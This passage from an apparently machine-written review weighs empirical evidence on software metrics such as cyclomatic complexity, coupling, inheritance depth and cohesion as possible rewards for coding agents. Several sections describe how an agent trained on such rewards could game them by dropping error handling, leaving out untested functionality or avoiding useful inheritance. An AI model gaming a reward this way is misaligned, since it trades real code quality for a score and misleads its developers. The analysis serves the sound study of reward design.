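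The metric is also less closely tied to testing than McCabe suggested. Shepperd cites Humphreys's argument about decision tables, which replace a series of IF statements with a list of conditions and results that the program looks up. A function that chooses among ten shipping rates with ten IFs has a complexity of 11. A version that looks up the rate in a table might have a complexity of 1 or 2, but a tester still has ten rates to check.

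Shepperd's objection that the metric does not account for jumps into and out of loops matters less now. Such jumps were common in Fortran programs, but most modern languages restrict them.

Shepperd's review of the early empirical studies found that cyclomatic complexity was an erratic predictor of error rates, development time and programmers' ability to recall code. In more than a third of the studies, a count of lines did better. Basili and Perricone (1984) reported that modules with higher complexity had fewer errors per thousand lines. This result is hard to interpret because complex modules are usually long, and dividing by length can distort the comparison, as Chowdhury and colleagues later found for complexity per line. Shepperd acknowledged that researchers disagreed about adjusting for size this way. The clearest pattern across the studies was a strong association between complexity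 and lines of code, and Shepperd concluded that for a large class of software the metric was no more than a proxy for length.

### Whether complexity is just length

Later researchers disagreed about how cyclomatic complexity relates to lines of code. In *Cyclomatic Complexity and Lines of Code*, Jay, Hale and colleagues (2009) analyzed files from about 2,200 open-source projects in C, C++ and Java. They found a linear relationship between the two so stable that they considered complexity to have no explanatory power of its own. NIST's guide had denied any consistent relationship, based on a handful of examples, including a module of 282 lines with a complexity of 1 and one of 30 lines with a complexity of 28. These examples show that length does not determine complexity, but longer code could still have a strong tendency to be more complex.

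Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues ran the largest test, in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC*, on 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions from open-source software. The table gives R², the share of the variation in complexity explained by a linear fit on code length.

| What they compared | Java | C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single methods or functions | 0.40 | 0.44 |
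| The same, after taking logarithms | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Totals for all methods or functions in a file | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| File totals, after taking logarithms | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The same code can support either conclusion. Jay and colleagues analyzed whole files using logarithms, and Landman and colleagues list the R² values from that study as 0.73 to 0.83 for the three languages. A regression method based on medians, which reduces the influence of unusual files, raised the values to between 0.87 and 0.97.

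Adding up the lengths and complexities of the functions in a file raises the correlation between the two measures because files contain different numbers of functions. This would happen even if a function's length and complexity were independent. Suppose length averages 10 lines with a standard deviation of 10, complexity averages 3 with a standard deviation of 3, and files average 10 functions, also with a standard deviation of 10. A file with 40 functions will then have about 400 lines and a total complexity of about 120, while a file with two functions will have about 20 lines and a total complexity of about 6. Across all files, the correlation between the two totals is 0.91 (R² = 0.83) because both depend mostly on the number of functions.

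Averaging can mislead in a similar way. According to Landman and colleagues, Basili and Perricone found no correlation between the length and complexity of individual modules. They then sorted 517 code segments into five groups by size and compared the groups' averages, which gave an R² of 0.94. Averaging removed the differences between modules of similar length, which are the differences a complexity metric should detect.

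Taking logarithms changes what counts as a large error. On the original scale, a few enormous functions dominate the fit, because a miss of 500 points matters far more than a miss of 5. On a logarithmic scale, only proportions matter, so predicting 4 for a function with a complexity of 2 is as bad as predicting 1,000 for one with a complexity of 500. For Java, the logarithmic fit is

complexity = 0.52 × lines^0.65,

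which predicts about 10 for a method of 100 lines. The actual values at that length mostly range from 1 to 40.

The high logarithmic R² is also due in large part to very short methods. Half of the Java methods have three lines or fewer and can hardly contain any branches. The logarithmic R² is 0.68 for all the methods but only 0.20 for the longest 10%, which have at least 20 lines. Part of this drop is expected, because a narrower range of lengths weakens any correlation. But long methods are the ones a reviewer would want to compare, and their length predicts their complexity poorly.

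The lower figure of 0.40 also depends on the choice of data, and rises to 0.59 without the longest 0.1% of Java methods. Landman and colleagues read ten of the very longest methods and found that five were clearly machine-generated. "Moderate" therefore probably understates the relationship slightly for ordinary handwritten methods, although length still leaves a lot of the variation in complexity unexplained.

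Landman and colleagues reasonably conclude that cyclomatic complexity is not redundant for single functions. They add that its sum over a file or system mainly measures size. In El Emam's study, the sum of complexities over a class had a rank correlation of 0.88 with lines of code. Because that correlation comes partly from adding up methods, it does not show that a single function's complexity is equally hard to separate from its length.

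But a metric isn't necessarily useful just because it differs from length. For example, the number of quotation marks also varies among methods of equal length, but nobody would expect it to predict maintenance costs. Landman and colleagues compared complexity only with length, not with defects or the effort needed to understand the code.

### Evidence from defects

Fenton and Ohlsson tested several common beliefs about metrics on two releases of a large telecommunications system. They had data on hundreds of modules and, unusually, distinguished faults that testers found before release from failures in operation. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* (1999), Fenton's summary of the study, reports that a small share of modules did account for most of the problems, with about 20% of modules containing 60% of the faults found before release and a similar share accounting for 80%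 of those found in operation.

Cyclomatic complexity was no better than lines of code at identifying the modules with the most faults. Both predicted the number of faults in a module reasonably well but predicted faults per line very poorly. Size did not explain why faults were concentrated in these modules, because the modules did not make up most of the code.

The most damaging result was that almost all the faults testers found before release were in modules that then had almost no failures in operation. Fenton argues that a high fault count before release is more likely to indicate thorough testing than poor code. Most validation studies had used faults from before release as their outcome, so a metric could appear valid by predicting where testers would look. Fenton studied a single system and does not claim that the result generalizes, but it shows that the choice of outcome can reverse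 a conclusion about which modules are bad.

In *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures* (2006), Nagappan, Ball and Zeller avoided this problem by using defects reported after release in five Microsoft products. They found complexity metrics that correlated with these defects in each product, but no single set worked in all five, and a model built on one product's history was useful only for similar products. A company can fit a new model to each product's records, but a single reward for a general coding agent could not be adjusted this way.

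Menzies, Greenwald and Frank (2007) made the best-known case for static metrics in *Data Mining Static Code Attributes to Learn Defect Predictors*. They thought researchers had spent too long arguing over which metric was best, and that how a model combines the measurements matters more. They trained a simple statistical classifier on lines of code, McCabe's measures and Halstead's symbol counts, using eight NASA data sets. On average, it flagged 71% of the defective modules and 25% of the defect-free ones.

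Suppose that 100 of a system's 1,000 modules are defective. A classifier with these rates would flag 71 of them, along with 225 of the 900 sound modules. A team that reviewed the 296 flagged modules would find 71% of the defective ones by reading about 30% of the modules, which is a good use of limited time. But only 24% of the flagged modules would be defective, so if training penalized every flagged module, about three out of four penalties would fall on sound code.

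The study also doesn't isolate the effect of cyclomatic complexity. The classifier could use lines of code, and the most informative measurements differed between data sets. A combination of metrics can predict defects well even if complexity contributes little, so this result is compatible with the weak results that El Emam's study and Xu's study of 52 metrics found after controlling for size.

### Evidence from readers

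In *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2019), Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues tested metrics against developers' understanding of code instead of defects. They asked 63 developers to read Java methods and recorded how long each developer took, whether the developer claimed to understand the method, and whether they could answer questions about it. They compared 444 of these evaluations with 121 metrics of the code, its documentation and the developers themselves. None of the metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, captured understandability. Models that combined several metrics did somewhat better, but not well enough for practical use. Individual differences probably explain part of this result, because a developer's experience, attention and familiarity with a library all affect a single reading and weaken any correlation with the code.

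Peitek, Apel and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 programmers while they worked out what short pieces of code did (*Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, 2021). The team compared 41 metrics with the programmers' brain activity, performance and own ratings, and found that the metrics explained these responses only to a limited degree. The length of the code affected the programmers' attention, and a larger vocabulary (more distinct symbols) increased the load on their working memory. Length and vocabulary are both closer to measures of size than to the number of branches. However, the sample was small, and short snippets leave little room for the tangled control flow that cyclomatic complexity is supposed to detect.

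Campbell (2018) developed cognitive complexity at SonarSource, which makes the SonarQube analyzer, to address the problem with nesting that Shepperd described. Each break in the linear flow of the code, such as an IF or a loop, adds one point, plus another for every level of nesting around it. Three IFs in a row score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while three nested IFs score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Cyclomatic complexity is 4 in both cases. A run of the same logical operator, as in `a and b and c`, adds only one point, on the theory that a reader takes it in as a unit.

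Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) tested the new cognitive complexity metric in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*. They combined data from earlier experiments, containing about 24,000 evaluations of 427 snippets. People took longer to understand code with a higher score and rated it as harder to understand. The results were mixed for how correctly they understood it and for physiological measures.

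This is the best evidence that a control-flow score reflects something about human readers, but longer code takes longer to read, so length alone could explain a correlation with reading time. Maintenance also depends on correct understanding, which reading time doesn't measure. If readers take longer over nested code but understand it equally well, nesting slows them down but may not cause mistakes. The strength of the evidence depends more on the number of snippets (427) than on the number of evaluations (24,000), because each snippet has only one score to compare with its readers' results.

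### Code that models write

All of this evidence comes from code that people wrote. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares human-written code directly with machine-written code. The researchers collected 787,562 functions in Python, Java and C from open-source repositories. Three language models wrote their own version of each function from its signature and docstring, a short description of what the function does.

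The models' functions were about half as long and had much lower cyclomatic complexity. But Chowdhury and colleagues found that the constant 1 in the complexity formula distorts comparisons between short and long code, so the last column of the table subtracts it from each average complexity before dividing by the average length.

| Language | Average lines, human / models | Average complexity, human / models | Decisions per 100 lines, human / models |
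| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 12.8 / 6.6 | 4.0 / 2.5 | 24 / 22 |
| Java | 14.1 / 7.8 | 3.7 / 2.2 | 19 / 16 |
| C | 26.4 / 11.4 | 6.0 / 3.3 | 19 / 20 |

The models' code branches about as often per line as human code, and slightly more often in C. Its lower complexity therefore comes almost entirely from being shorter. Improta and colleagues believe the models' functions are shorter because they leave out error handling, edge cases and input checks. A complexity penalty would have rewarded these omissions. The models' code also scored 7 to 10 points better on the Maintainability Index, but the researchers warn that this follows mechanically from its shorter length.

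The study also found that, in human-written Java, cyclomatic complexity had a correlation of about 0.49 with the number of defects, which fell to 0.13 after controlling for code size. The correlation for nesting depth fell from about 0.49 to 0.15, and most of the other associations between structure and total defects were also small. No metric had an adjusted correlation above 0.21 in either direction with the number of security weaknesses, for any language or author.

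Even the remaining correlation of 0.13 is doubtful, because the study counts static analyzer findings as defects. One of the Java rules flags methods with high cyclomatic complexity, and such problems were among the most common in the human-written Java code, so the metric is partly being correlated with itself. The study can show that complexity poorly predicts what static analyzers report, but it doesn't measure how often the code fails or how hard it is to change.

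The relationship was reversed for one model, DeepSeek-Coder. Its functions with lower complexity had more findings about how functions and classes were organized, with adjusted correlations of −0.29 for Python and −0.26 for Java. Improta and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to produce simple scaffolding that the code never uses. They consider the pattern specific to this model, but a reward for low complexity would have reinforced that tendency.

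The models in the main comparison, which include GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, are several generations old and wrote isolated functions without access to a repository. Current agents may leave out less. The dependence on size is less likely to be specific to old models, since it also appeared in the human-written code.

### Code that models read

If agents also do the maintenance, complexity might matter because it makes code harder for them to understand. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila, 2026) tested two older models by asking them what each of 300 short Python functions would return for a given input. It sorted the functions into three bands by cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's accuracy fell from 94% in the lowest band to 53% in the highest, and CodeLlama's fell from 87% to 47%. On a subset of 60 functions,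 the models also gave worse answers about what the more complex functions were for and how those functions handled unusual inputs.

The study did not control for lines of code. Its regression included Halstead volume, which is related to length, and higher cyclomatic complexity was still associated with more errors. But it also included a "branching factor" that counts IFs and loops, which make up most of what cyclomatic complexity counts. With this factor held constant, the coefficient for cyclomatic complexity mainly reflects the few things the branching factor leaves out, such as logical operators, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding branches to code of a fixed length.

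A larger problem is that the functions in the lowest band all came from three relatively easy benchmarks, while those in the highest band all came from two harder ones, LeetCode and BigCodeBench-Hard. The functions in the highest band may therefore implement harder algorithms or use less familiar libraries, either of which could cause errors regardless of the number of branches.

The published results suggest that complexity was not the main cause of the models' errors. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored 65% on LeetCode and 47% on BigCodeBench-Hard, and CodeLlama showed a similar gap, even though 80% of the LeetCode functions were in the highest complexity band, compared with 71% of those from BigCodeBench-Hard.

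The test also differed from an agent's work. Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues told the models to give only the final value, so the models had to trace every branch and loop without writing down any steps. An agent can reason through the code at length or run it. Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues also cite Xie and colleagues, who argue that traditional metrics may not fully capture what makes code difficult for models once code length is controlled for, and propose a separate complexity measure for models.

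## Coupling and inheritance depth as predictors

Cyclomatic complexity measures the branching inside functions, while CBO, RFC and DIT measure how classes depend on one another. The case for these three metrics is that a programmer changing one class often has to read several others, and sometimes change them too.

### How coupling and depth could make code harder to change

*A Methodology for Validating Software Product Metrics* (El Emam, 2000) cites Parnas's theory that software is easier to understand and modify when the parts of each module belong together and the modules depend little on one another. Dependence could make a change more work by spreading it to other modules. In the earlier bank program, `Transfer` relies on `withdraw` to return True or False. If a programmer makes `withdraw` raise an error when the balance is too low, `Transfer` has to change too.

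Coupling could also slow down reading. El Emam (2001), in *Object-Oriented Metrics*, describes a theory by Cant and colleagues that divides the difficulty of understanding a piece of code into the difficulty of the piece itself, the difficulty of the pieces it depends on, and the work of tracing the links between them. Tracing interrupts the reader, who has to leave one method to look up another and may lose track of the first. But the same line of theory holds that programmers become familiar with code that many classes use, so they may need little effort to follow a link to it. CBO counts links to familiar and obscure classes equally.

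Some experiments suggest that spreading a program over many classes makes it harder to follow. In a study by Boehm-Davis and colleagues (1992), which El Emam reviews, students and professionals changed programs written in three styles: as a single sequence, divided into functions, or object-oriented without inheritance. The object-oriented versions generally took the students longest, and the effect was similar but weaker for professionals. Wiedenbeck and colleagues (1999) found that novices understood a small C++ program better than an equivalent one in Pascal, but their answers about what a larger C++ program with inheritance did were not much better than guesses. The programs in these experiments differed in more than their coupling, so the results don't support any particular metric.

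There are good arguments both for and against deep inheritance. A deep hierarchy spreads a class's behavior across its parents, so a reader has to look in several places to understand it. *A Review of Experimental Investigations into Object-Oriented Technology* (Deligiannis, Shepperd and colleagues, 2002) describes the "yo-yo problem", in which a reader follows a call up to a parent class and finds that the parent's method calls another method that a subclass has redefined. It also describes the "fragile base class", a parent that programmers cannot safely change because its subclasses may then have to change too.

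But inheritance also removes duplication. `Savings` inherits `deposit` and `withdraw` from `Account`. A programmer could reduce the DIT of `Savings` from 1 to 0 by copying both methods into it instead of inheriting them, but the check that an amount is positive would then exist in two places, and anyone who corrected one copy would have to remember to correct the other. A higher DIT could therefore mean more or less work, depending on how much of the work is reading code and how much is keeping copies consistent.

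### Coupling, depth and faults

In the study that did most to establish these metrics, Basili and colleagues had eight student teams in a graduate course each write a video rental system in C++ to the same requirements. Experienced professionals tested the systems and found 268 faults in 58 of the 180 classes. The table shows how much of the uncertainty about faults each metric accounted for on its own, using a version of R² for logistic regression that rarely gets close to 1.

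| Metric | All classes | New or heavily modified | User interface | Database |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBO | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| RFC | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| DIT | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Higher values of all three metrics were associated with more faults in every group of classes. RFC was the strongest predictor in each of the three subgroups. Basili and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation for why CBO predicted faults so much better in user interface classes than in database classes.

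A model that combined the metrics flagged 80 classes, which included 48 of the 58 faulty ones and contained 250 of the 268 faults. A model built from conventional code metrics flagged 112 classes, which contained only 231 faults. The comparison was not quite fair, because only the first model also took into account whether a class was new or reused, which was a strong predictor.

Basili and colleagues also overstated the certainty of the associations by counting each fault as an independent observation, so a class with ten faults counted ten times. This turned 180 classes into 390 observations, even though faults in the same class have identical metric values and probably share some causes. They also did not control for code size, which is a particular problem for RFC because RFC closely tracks class length.

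Subramanyam and Krishnan (2003) analyzed industrial software written in C++ and Java in *Empirical Analysis of CK Metrics for Object-Oriented Design Complexity*. After controlling for size, they found that the metrics they tested, including CBO and DIT, were still significantly associated with defects, though the effects differed between the two languages. They also tested whether CBO and DIT interact, meaning that the effect of additional coupling depends on how deep the class is in its hierarchy. If so, a fixed penalty per coupled class would be wrong for some classes.

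In *Empirical Validation of Object-Oriented Metrics on Open Source Software for Fault Prediction*, Gyimóthy, Ferenc and Siket (2005) compared the metrics of classes in the Mozilla web browser with the faults in its public bug database. CBO was the best single predictor, but lines of code also did fairly well and are easier to compute. They considered DIT untrustworthy.

The following table compares these results with two size-controlled studies described earlier.

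| Study | Code | Treatment of size | CBO | DIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basili and colleagues | Student C++ projects | None | More faults | More faults |
| El Emam and colleagues | C++ telecommunications framework | Controlled | No association after control | No association even before control |
| Subramanyam and Krishnan | Industrial C++ and Java | Controlled | Associated, but differently by language | Associated, but differently by language |
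| Gyimóthy and colleagues | Mozilla | Tested as a competing predictor | Best predictor | Unreliable |
| Xu and colleagues | Applications built around language models | Controlled | Failed their test | Failed their test |

In his 2001 review, El Emam drew conclusions only from studies that controlled for size, and he considered coupling the most promising of the object-oriented measures. Three of his own group's studies tested narrower coupling measures that distinguish the direction and type of a dependency, such as the number of other classes with methods that take a given class as a parameter. Four of these measures were tested on all three systems, but none was associated with faults in all of them. Three were associated with faults in two systems, and the fourth in only one. El Emam suspected that the type of coupling that matters depends on how designers approached the system.

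Some researchers expected coupling to do no harm until a class depended on more classes than a programmer could keep in mind, because people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. Studies by El Emam's group found no such threshold for the measures they tested. A developer who wants to penalize only "excessive" coupling would therefore have little evidence for choosing a cut-off.

A correlation between coupling and faults does not show that reducing coupling will reduce faults, as El Emam's group pointed out. The most important classes in a system may have both complicated jobs and many connections, and removing connections would not simplify the jobs. Two years later, El Emam nevertheless argued that if a coupling metric is a good leading indicator of faults, a team can minimize coupling during design and know that it is reducing the cost of rework.

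A more recent argument for a low RFC has the same weakness. Stavtsev and Bugayenko (2024), in *Evaluating the Dependency Between Cyclomatic Complexity and Response For Class*, analyzed 862,517 Java classes and found a correlation of 0.79 between RFC and the total cyclomatic complexity of a class. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to a few enormous classes, was 0.59. They concluded that programmers should write classes with fewer methods. But their version of RFC counts only the methods in the class, not the methods it calls elsewhere, and both this count and total complexity grow as a class gets longer. Splitting a class in two would give each half a lower score on both metrics, whether or not the result was easier to maintain.

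### A relationship that may not be a straight line

The evidence on inheritance depth (DIT) conflicts even among studies that controlled for size. El Emam's review lists two studies of Java programs in which depth was related to faults and two of C++ programs in which it was not. He called the evidence "equivocal" and suspected that some other property that varies with depth was responsible.

The relationship between inheritance depth and faults may instead be curved. *Validating Object-oriented Design Metrics* (2000), a study of a commercial Java application, reports a quadratic relationship, which its theory of how familiar programmers are with each class had predicted. In *Size, Inheritance, Change and Fault-proneness in C# software*, Gatrell and Counsell (2010) found that changes and faults were most common in a middle range of depths. They took this as support for an optimal level of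 inheritance beyond which maintenance becomes difficult. The drop in faults at greater depths does not fit that interpretation well, unless programmers work on the deepest classes less often.

A penalty that grows with every level of inheritance is appropriate only if deeper inheritance is always worse. If faults peak at a middle depth, such a penalty would reward an agent for moving some classes from deeper levels toward that peak.

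### Experiments on inheritance

Researchers can write the same program with and without inheritance, which they can't do for most of the other properties in this literature. They can therefore test its causal effect directly by giving the versions to different people and measuring how long they take to make the same change.

*Evaluating inheritance depth on the maintainability of object-oriented software* (Daly, Brooks and colleagues, 1996) reports the first of these experiments, each with about 30 participants. Participants had to add a class to a C++ program that either used inheritance or was "flat", with the inherited code copied into each class. They finished significantly faster with three levels of inheritance than with the flat version, and a repetition with more experienced participants also favored inheritance. With five levels they took longer on average than with the flat version,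 but the difference was not statistically significant.

Later experiments did not support this result's suggestion that a little inheritance helps and a lot of it hurts. Cartwright repeated the three-level comparison with ten undergraduates, and those with the flat program took 40% less time. Harrison and colleagues (2000) gave undergraduates similar programs on paper and 45 minutes to work out what the programs printed, draw the inheritance diagram and mark where a change was needed. They compared only the correctness of the answers, and participants made more mistakes with both the three-level and five-level versions than with the flat ones. According to Tempero, Yang and Noble (2013), Harrison's results also suggest that a system's size and functionality may affect how easy it is to understand more than the amount of inheritance does.

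Prechelt, Unger and colleagues (2003), in *A Controlled Experiment on Inheritance Depth as a Cost Factor*, thought the earlier programs were unrealistically simple. The programs in the three-level comparisons had fewer than 400 lines, and a reader could guess what each class did from its name. Their own experiment used a Java program that displays stock exchange data, with 2,470 lines in its flat version, 1,344 with three levels of inheritance and 1,200 with five. They also gave participants a printed class diagram, since a modern programming environment would provide one.

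They ran the experiment with 57 graduate students, who averaged eight years of programming experience, and then with 58 less experienced undergraduates. They divided each group among the three versions so that expected ability was similar across versions. The results varied by task. In the table, "faster" means the difference had a one-sided p-value below 0.1, a fairly lenient standard.

| Task | Participants | Result |
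| --- | --- | --- |
| Convert two-digit years to four digits | Graduates | Flat and five-level faster than three-level |
| Add two new displays | Graduates | Flat faster than both others |
| Add a first new display | Undergraduates | Flat and three-level faster than five-level |
| Add a second, similar display | Undergraduates | Five-level faster than both others |

The last row is the most informative. In the five-level program, a participant who had designed the first display well could copy that class, change its name and parent, and add it to the menu. The other versions required more work. Deep inheritance had slowed the first task and then made the second one easier, as its advocates would expect. However, some students, mainly weaker ones, gave up during the last task. This happened most often in the five-level group, so the results somewhat exaggerate that group's advantage.

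In the year conversion, the five-level program needed only half as many edits as the flat one, but participants were no faster with it. The flat group earned all the available points and the five-level group earned 80%, a difference that was not quite significant. Most errors were places participants forgot to change, which a text search would have found. An agent that routinely searches the whole repository might not make this mistake, so scattered code could cause agents fewer problems than it caused these students.

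These experiments all measured one or two changes to unfamiliar code. Duplication causes most of its problems later, when someone corrects one copy and forgets the others, which is unlikely to happen in a single session. The experiments may therefore underestimate the benefits of inheritance. Tempero and colleagues suggest that the programs may also have been too small for inheritance to be the main influence on effort.

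### The number of methods to trace

Prechelt and colleagues concluded that asking for the best inheritance depth was a mistake, and they looked for a better explanation of how long participants took. They combined their own data with those of Daly and Cartwright, giving 16 groups of participants who had added a class to a program. For each task, they counted the methods someone would have to understand to reach a reasonable solution, including the methods those methods call.

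This count accounted for 84% of the variation in the groups' average times, compared with 10% for inheritance depth. The fitted line was

time in minutes = 28 + 6.9 × methods to understand.

The number of times a reader had to move up or down the hierarchy accounted for 55% of the variation in time, and added nothing once the model included the number of methods. With separate slopes for the more and less experienced groups (5.9 and 8.9 minutes per method), the model accounted for 94%. When depth was added to these models, its coefficient was slightly negative, at about three minutes less per level. That estimate is too uncertain to show that depth helps, but it doesn't support the idea that depth does harm beyond adding methods for a reader to trace.

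The 84% is less impressive than it looks because much of the fit comes from people taking longer with a large, complicated program than with a small, simple one. The groups fall into two clusters, since tasks in the stock exchange program required participants to understand at least 13 methods, and those in the earlier programs required between three and seven. The two sets of experiments also differed in other ways, such as who decided when a solution was finished.

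The model also fails to explain the result that prompted it. In Daly's first three-level experiment, participants had to understand three methods in the flat program and five in the program with inheritance. The formula predicts about 49 minutes for the flat program and 63 for the one with inheritance, but the participants with inheritance were faster. The number of methods predicts effort across tasks much better than depth does, but it does not resolve the disagreement about whether moderate inheritance helps. In their published abstract, Prechelt and colleagues call the number of methods "one such factor", which seems about right.

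A tool also cannot compute this number from the code alone, because it depends on the change being made. RFC is the closest standard metric, since it also counts distinct methods that a reader may have to follow. But it includes every method that the class has or directly calls, even those irrelevant to the task, and it stops after one step, while a maintainer may have to follow a chain of calls much further.

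### Effort on four equivalent systems

In *Questioning Software Maintenance Metrics*, Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus (2012) measured maintenance effort on whole systems. They hired six developers to perform three maintenance tasks on four systems that did the same thing but differed in design. They then checked whether common maintainability measures, including structural metrics and the Maintainability Index, agreed with one another and with the effort the developers needed.

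Which system looked most maintainable depended on the metric. Only system size and low cohesion, meaning classes whose methods have little to do with each other, were strongly associated with more effort. In most studies of size, a larger system may be larger because it does more, but these four systems had the same functionality.

However, with only four systems, a measure unrelated to effort would still rank them in exactly the right order one time in 24. Among ten such measures, if they were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is about one in three. A useful metric could also easily fail with so few systems. The study is valuable mainly because it measured the work itself instead of faults or commits, and coupling did not stand out on that measure. Sjøberg and colleagues also warn that improving the parts of a system that score worst on such metrics may cause more problems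 for the system as a whole.

### Why coupling has the stronger case

There is a plausible mechanism by which more coupling would mostly make code worse, and several studies found an association that remained after controlling for size: Tahir and colleagues for CBO, Xu and colleagues for RFC, and Chowdhury and colleagues for the number of calls to other methods. But the associations are modest and vary with the system, the language and the definition of coupling, and El Emam's telecommunications study found none. None of the studies above reduced a program's coupling while keeping everything else the same and then measured how much work the next change took.

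DIT is the only one of the three that researchers have tested by changing it directly. Deeper inheritance sped people up, slowed them down or made no difference, depending on the task. This suggests that depth has no general effect, which is a stronger reason not to use DIT as a target than a lack of evidence would be. Coupling is useful for choosing which classes to review, preferably along with size, but its value as a reward is still a reasonable, untested hypothesis.

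### The same metrics in AI-generated code

If models wrote much more tightly coupled code than humans do, there might be a practical reason to penalize coupling anyway. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, looked for such differences in public repositories. They searched for comments in which developers credited a model, such as "by ChatGPT", and identified the function, class or file each comment referred to. They then matched this code with human-written code in the same language from the same repository, dating from before the first known use of AI there. In most cases the human code had to be within 20% of the same length, so the comparison already controls for size.

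They report the differences as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In Java, none of the object-oriented metrics differed significantly. In Python, the human-written classes had slightly higher CBO and RFC, and the AI-generated ones had slightly higher DIT (d between 0.06 and 0.13). The largest difference was in C++, where human-written classes had deeper inheritance (d = 0.22). If the values were normally distributed, a randomly chosen human-written class would have deeper inheritance than a randomly chosen AI-generated one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

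Mao and colleagues computed the C++ and Python metrics with Understand, whose version of RFC leaves out methods called in other classes. The Python result for RFC may therefore reflect the number of methods more than connections between classes. The sample also contains only code that developers kept, often after editing it, and labeled as AI-generated. Most of it came from general-purpose chatbots, and the data end in 2025. Code that an agent writes and commits with little supervision could look different.

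In the same repositories, changes that involved AI-generated code needed more follow-up edits over the next 30 and 90 days and took longer to stabilize. If code quality caused this, the structural metrics did not reflect it. But Mao and colleagues took their human-written code from periods when a project was mature and its size was fairly stable, and code from such periods may need fewer edits whoever wrote it.

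Because AI-generated and human-written classes have similar average coupling, there is no large excess for a reward to remove. In Python, AI-generated classes already have slightly lower CBO than the human classes they were matched with, and pushing it lower would take the agent away from normal practice without any evidence that the code would be easier to change. Rewarding low CBO could still influence training, because an agent's solutions to a single task may differ in CBO, and standardizing rewards within each group of solutions would magnify those differences.

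DIT varies less. Mao and colleagues found low values in both human-written and AI-generated C++ code, and Basili and colleagues found a median of zero in student projects. Many groups of solutions would therefore tie, and the penalty would matter only when one solution used inheritance and the others did not. If four passing solutions have depths of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the standardized advantages are about +0.58 for each solution with depth 0 and −1.73 for the one with depth 1, however small the penalty. The agent would learn to avoid inheritance even on tasks where inheritance saves the next programmer work.

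## What happened when programs were refactored to improve their metrics

Most of the evidence so far comes from code whose programmers were not trying to lower a metric. In search-based refactoring, by contrast, an algorithm makes many refactorings to a program and keeps the ones that improve a metric. A refactoring is an edit that reorganizes code without changing what it does, such as moving a method from a class to its parent.

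Harman and Clark (2004), in *Metrics Are Fitness Functions Too*, argued that a software metric can serve as the fitness function for this kind of search, meaning the score that the search is meant to increase. They also suggested using searches to study the metrics. In a later overview, Harman, Clark and Ó Cinnéide (2013) reported that this had revealed "startling conflicts" between metrics that were supposed to measure the same attribute.

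### How the search works

The simplest version is hill climbing. Code-Imp, a research tool for Java, does it as follows:

1. Pick a class at random, and one of 14 types of refactoring.
2. List the legal refactorings of that type for that class, pick one at random and apply it.
3. Recompute the metrics.
4. Keep the edit if the fitness function has improved and undo it if not, then start again.

The search accepts an edit only if it improves the score, so it can get stuck where no single edit helps but two together would.

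Genetic search reduces this problem by working on many candidates at once. *MultiRefactor* (Mohan and Greer, 2017) describes a Java tool that starts with 50 random sequences of refactorings. It creates new sequences by cutting two existing ones and joining the start of one to the end of the other, leaving out any edits that no longer apply. It often adds a random refactoring at the end. The tool then ranks the old and new sequences by the metric, keeps the best 50, and repeats this for 100 generations.

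These searches resemble reinforcement learning, which also samples several candidates and favors those that score best. But a coding agent has more ways to improve its score, because it can make any edit, while a search chooses from a fixed list. An agent can also leave out functionality that no test checks, whereas refactorings are supposed to preserve all functionality. Any problems in these searches therefore occur even though the optimizer cannot use the most obvious shortcut, which is to remove functionality.

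### Five measures of cohesion

A class is cohesive if its methods and data belong together. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure cohesion, and in *Experimental Assessment of Software Metrics Using Automated Refactoring* (2012), Ó Cinnéide, Tratt and colleagues tested whether five of them respond to edits in the same way. They ran the refactoring tool Code-Imp on eight open-source Java systems totaling about 300,000 lines of code. They kept any refactoring that improved at least one of the five metrics and recorded how the others changed.

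The search made 3,453 refactorings. Five metrics form ten pairs, and each pair was compared once per refactoring, which gave 34,530 comparisons. In 45% of them, both metrics improved, both got worse or neither changed. In 17%, one changed and the other did not. In the remaining 38%, one metric improved while the other got worse.

The observed rate of conflict is close to what chance would produce. Given the published rates at which each metric rose and fell, about 40% of comparisons would have conflicted if the five metrics had moved independently. Pairs of metrics differed widely, however. Three of the metrics (LSCC, TCC and SCOM) had rank correlations with one another of about 0.6 to 0.7, while the other two (CC and LCOM5) usually moved in opposite directions.

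Ó Cinnéide and colleagues note that most random refactorings make every cohesion metric worse. The search rejected those edits, so they were not counted as agreement. The five metrics may therefore agree quite well about which edits are bad and still disagree about which are good. Agreement about good edits matters more for a training target, because optimization concentrates on the edits that score well.

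The definitions of two of the metrics show how such disagreements arise. Tight class cohesion (TCC) is the share of method pairs that use at least one field in common. Low-level similarity-based class cohesion (LSCC) is the share of method pairs in which both methods use a given field, averaged over all the fields.

Suppose a class has three methods that all use the field `points`, and a second field, `label`, that only one of them uses. All three pairs of methods share `points`, so TCC is 1. LSCC is the average of 1 for `points` and 0 for `label`, which is 0.5. Moving `label` into the parent class raises the original class's LSCC to 1 and leaves its TCC unchanged. If the parent has several methods but no fields, its LSCC is 0 by definition, and it stays at 0 after the move because none of the parent's methods use `label`. The move therefore raises one class's LSCC without lowering the other's,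 even though it puts `label` further from the only method that needs it.

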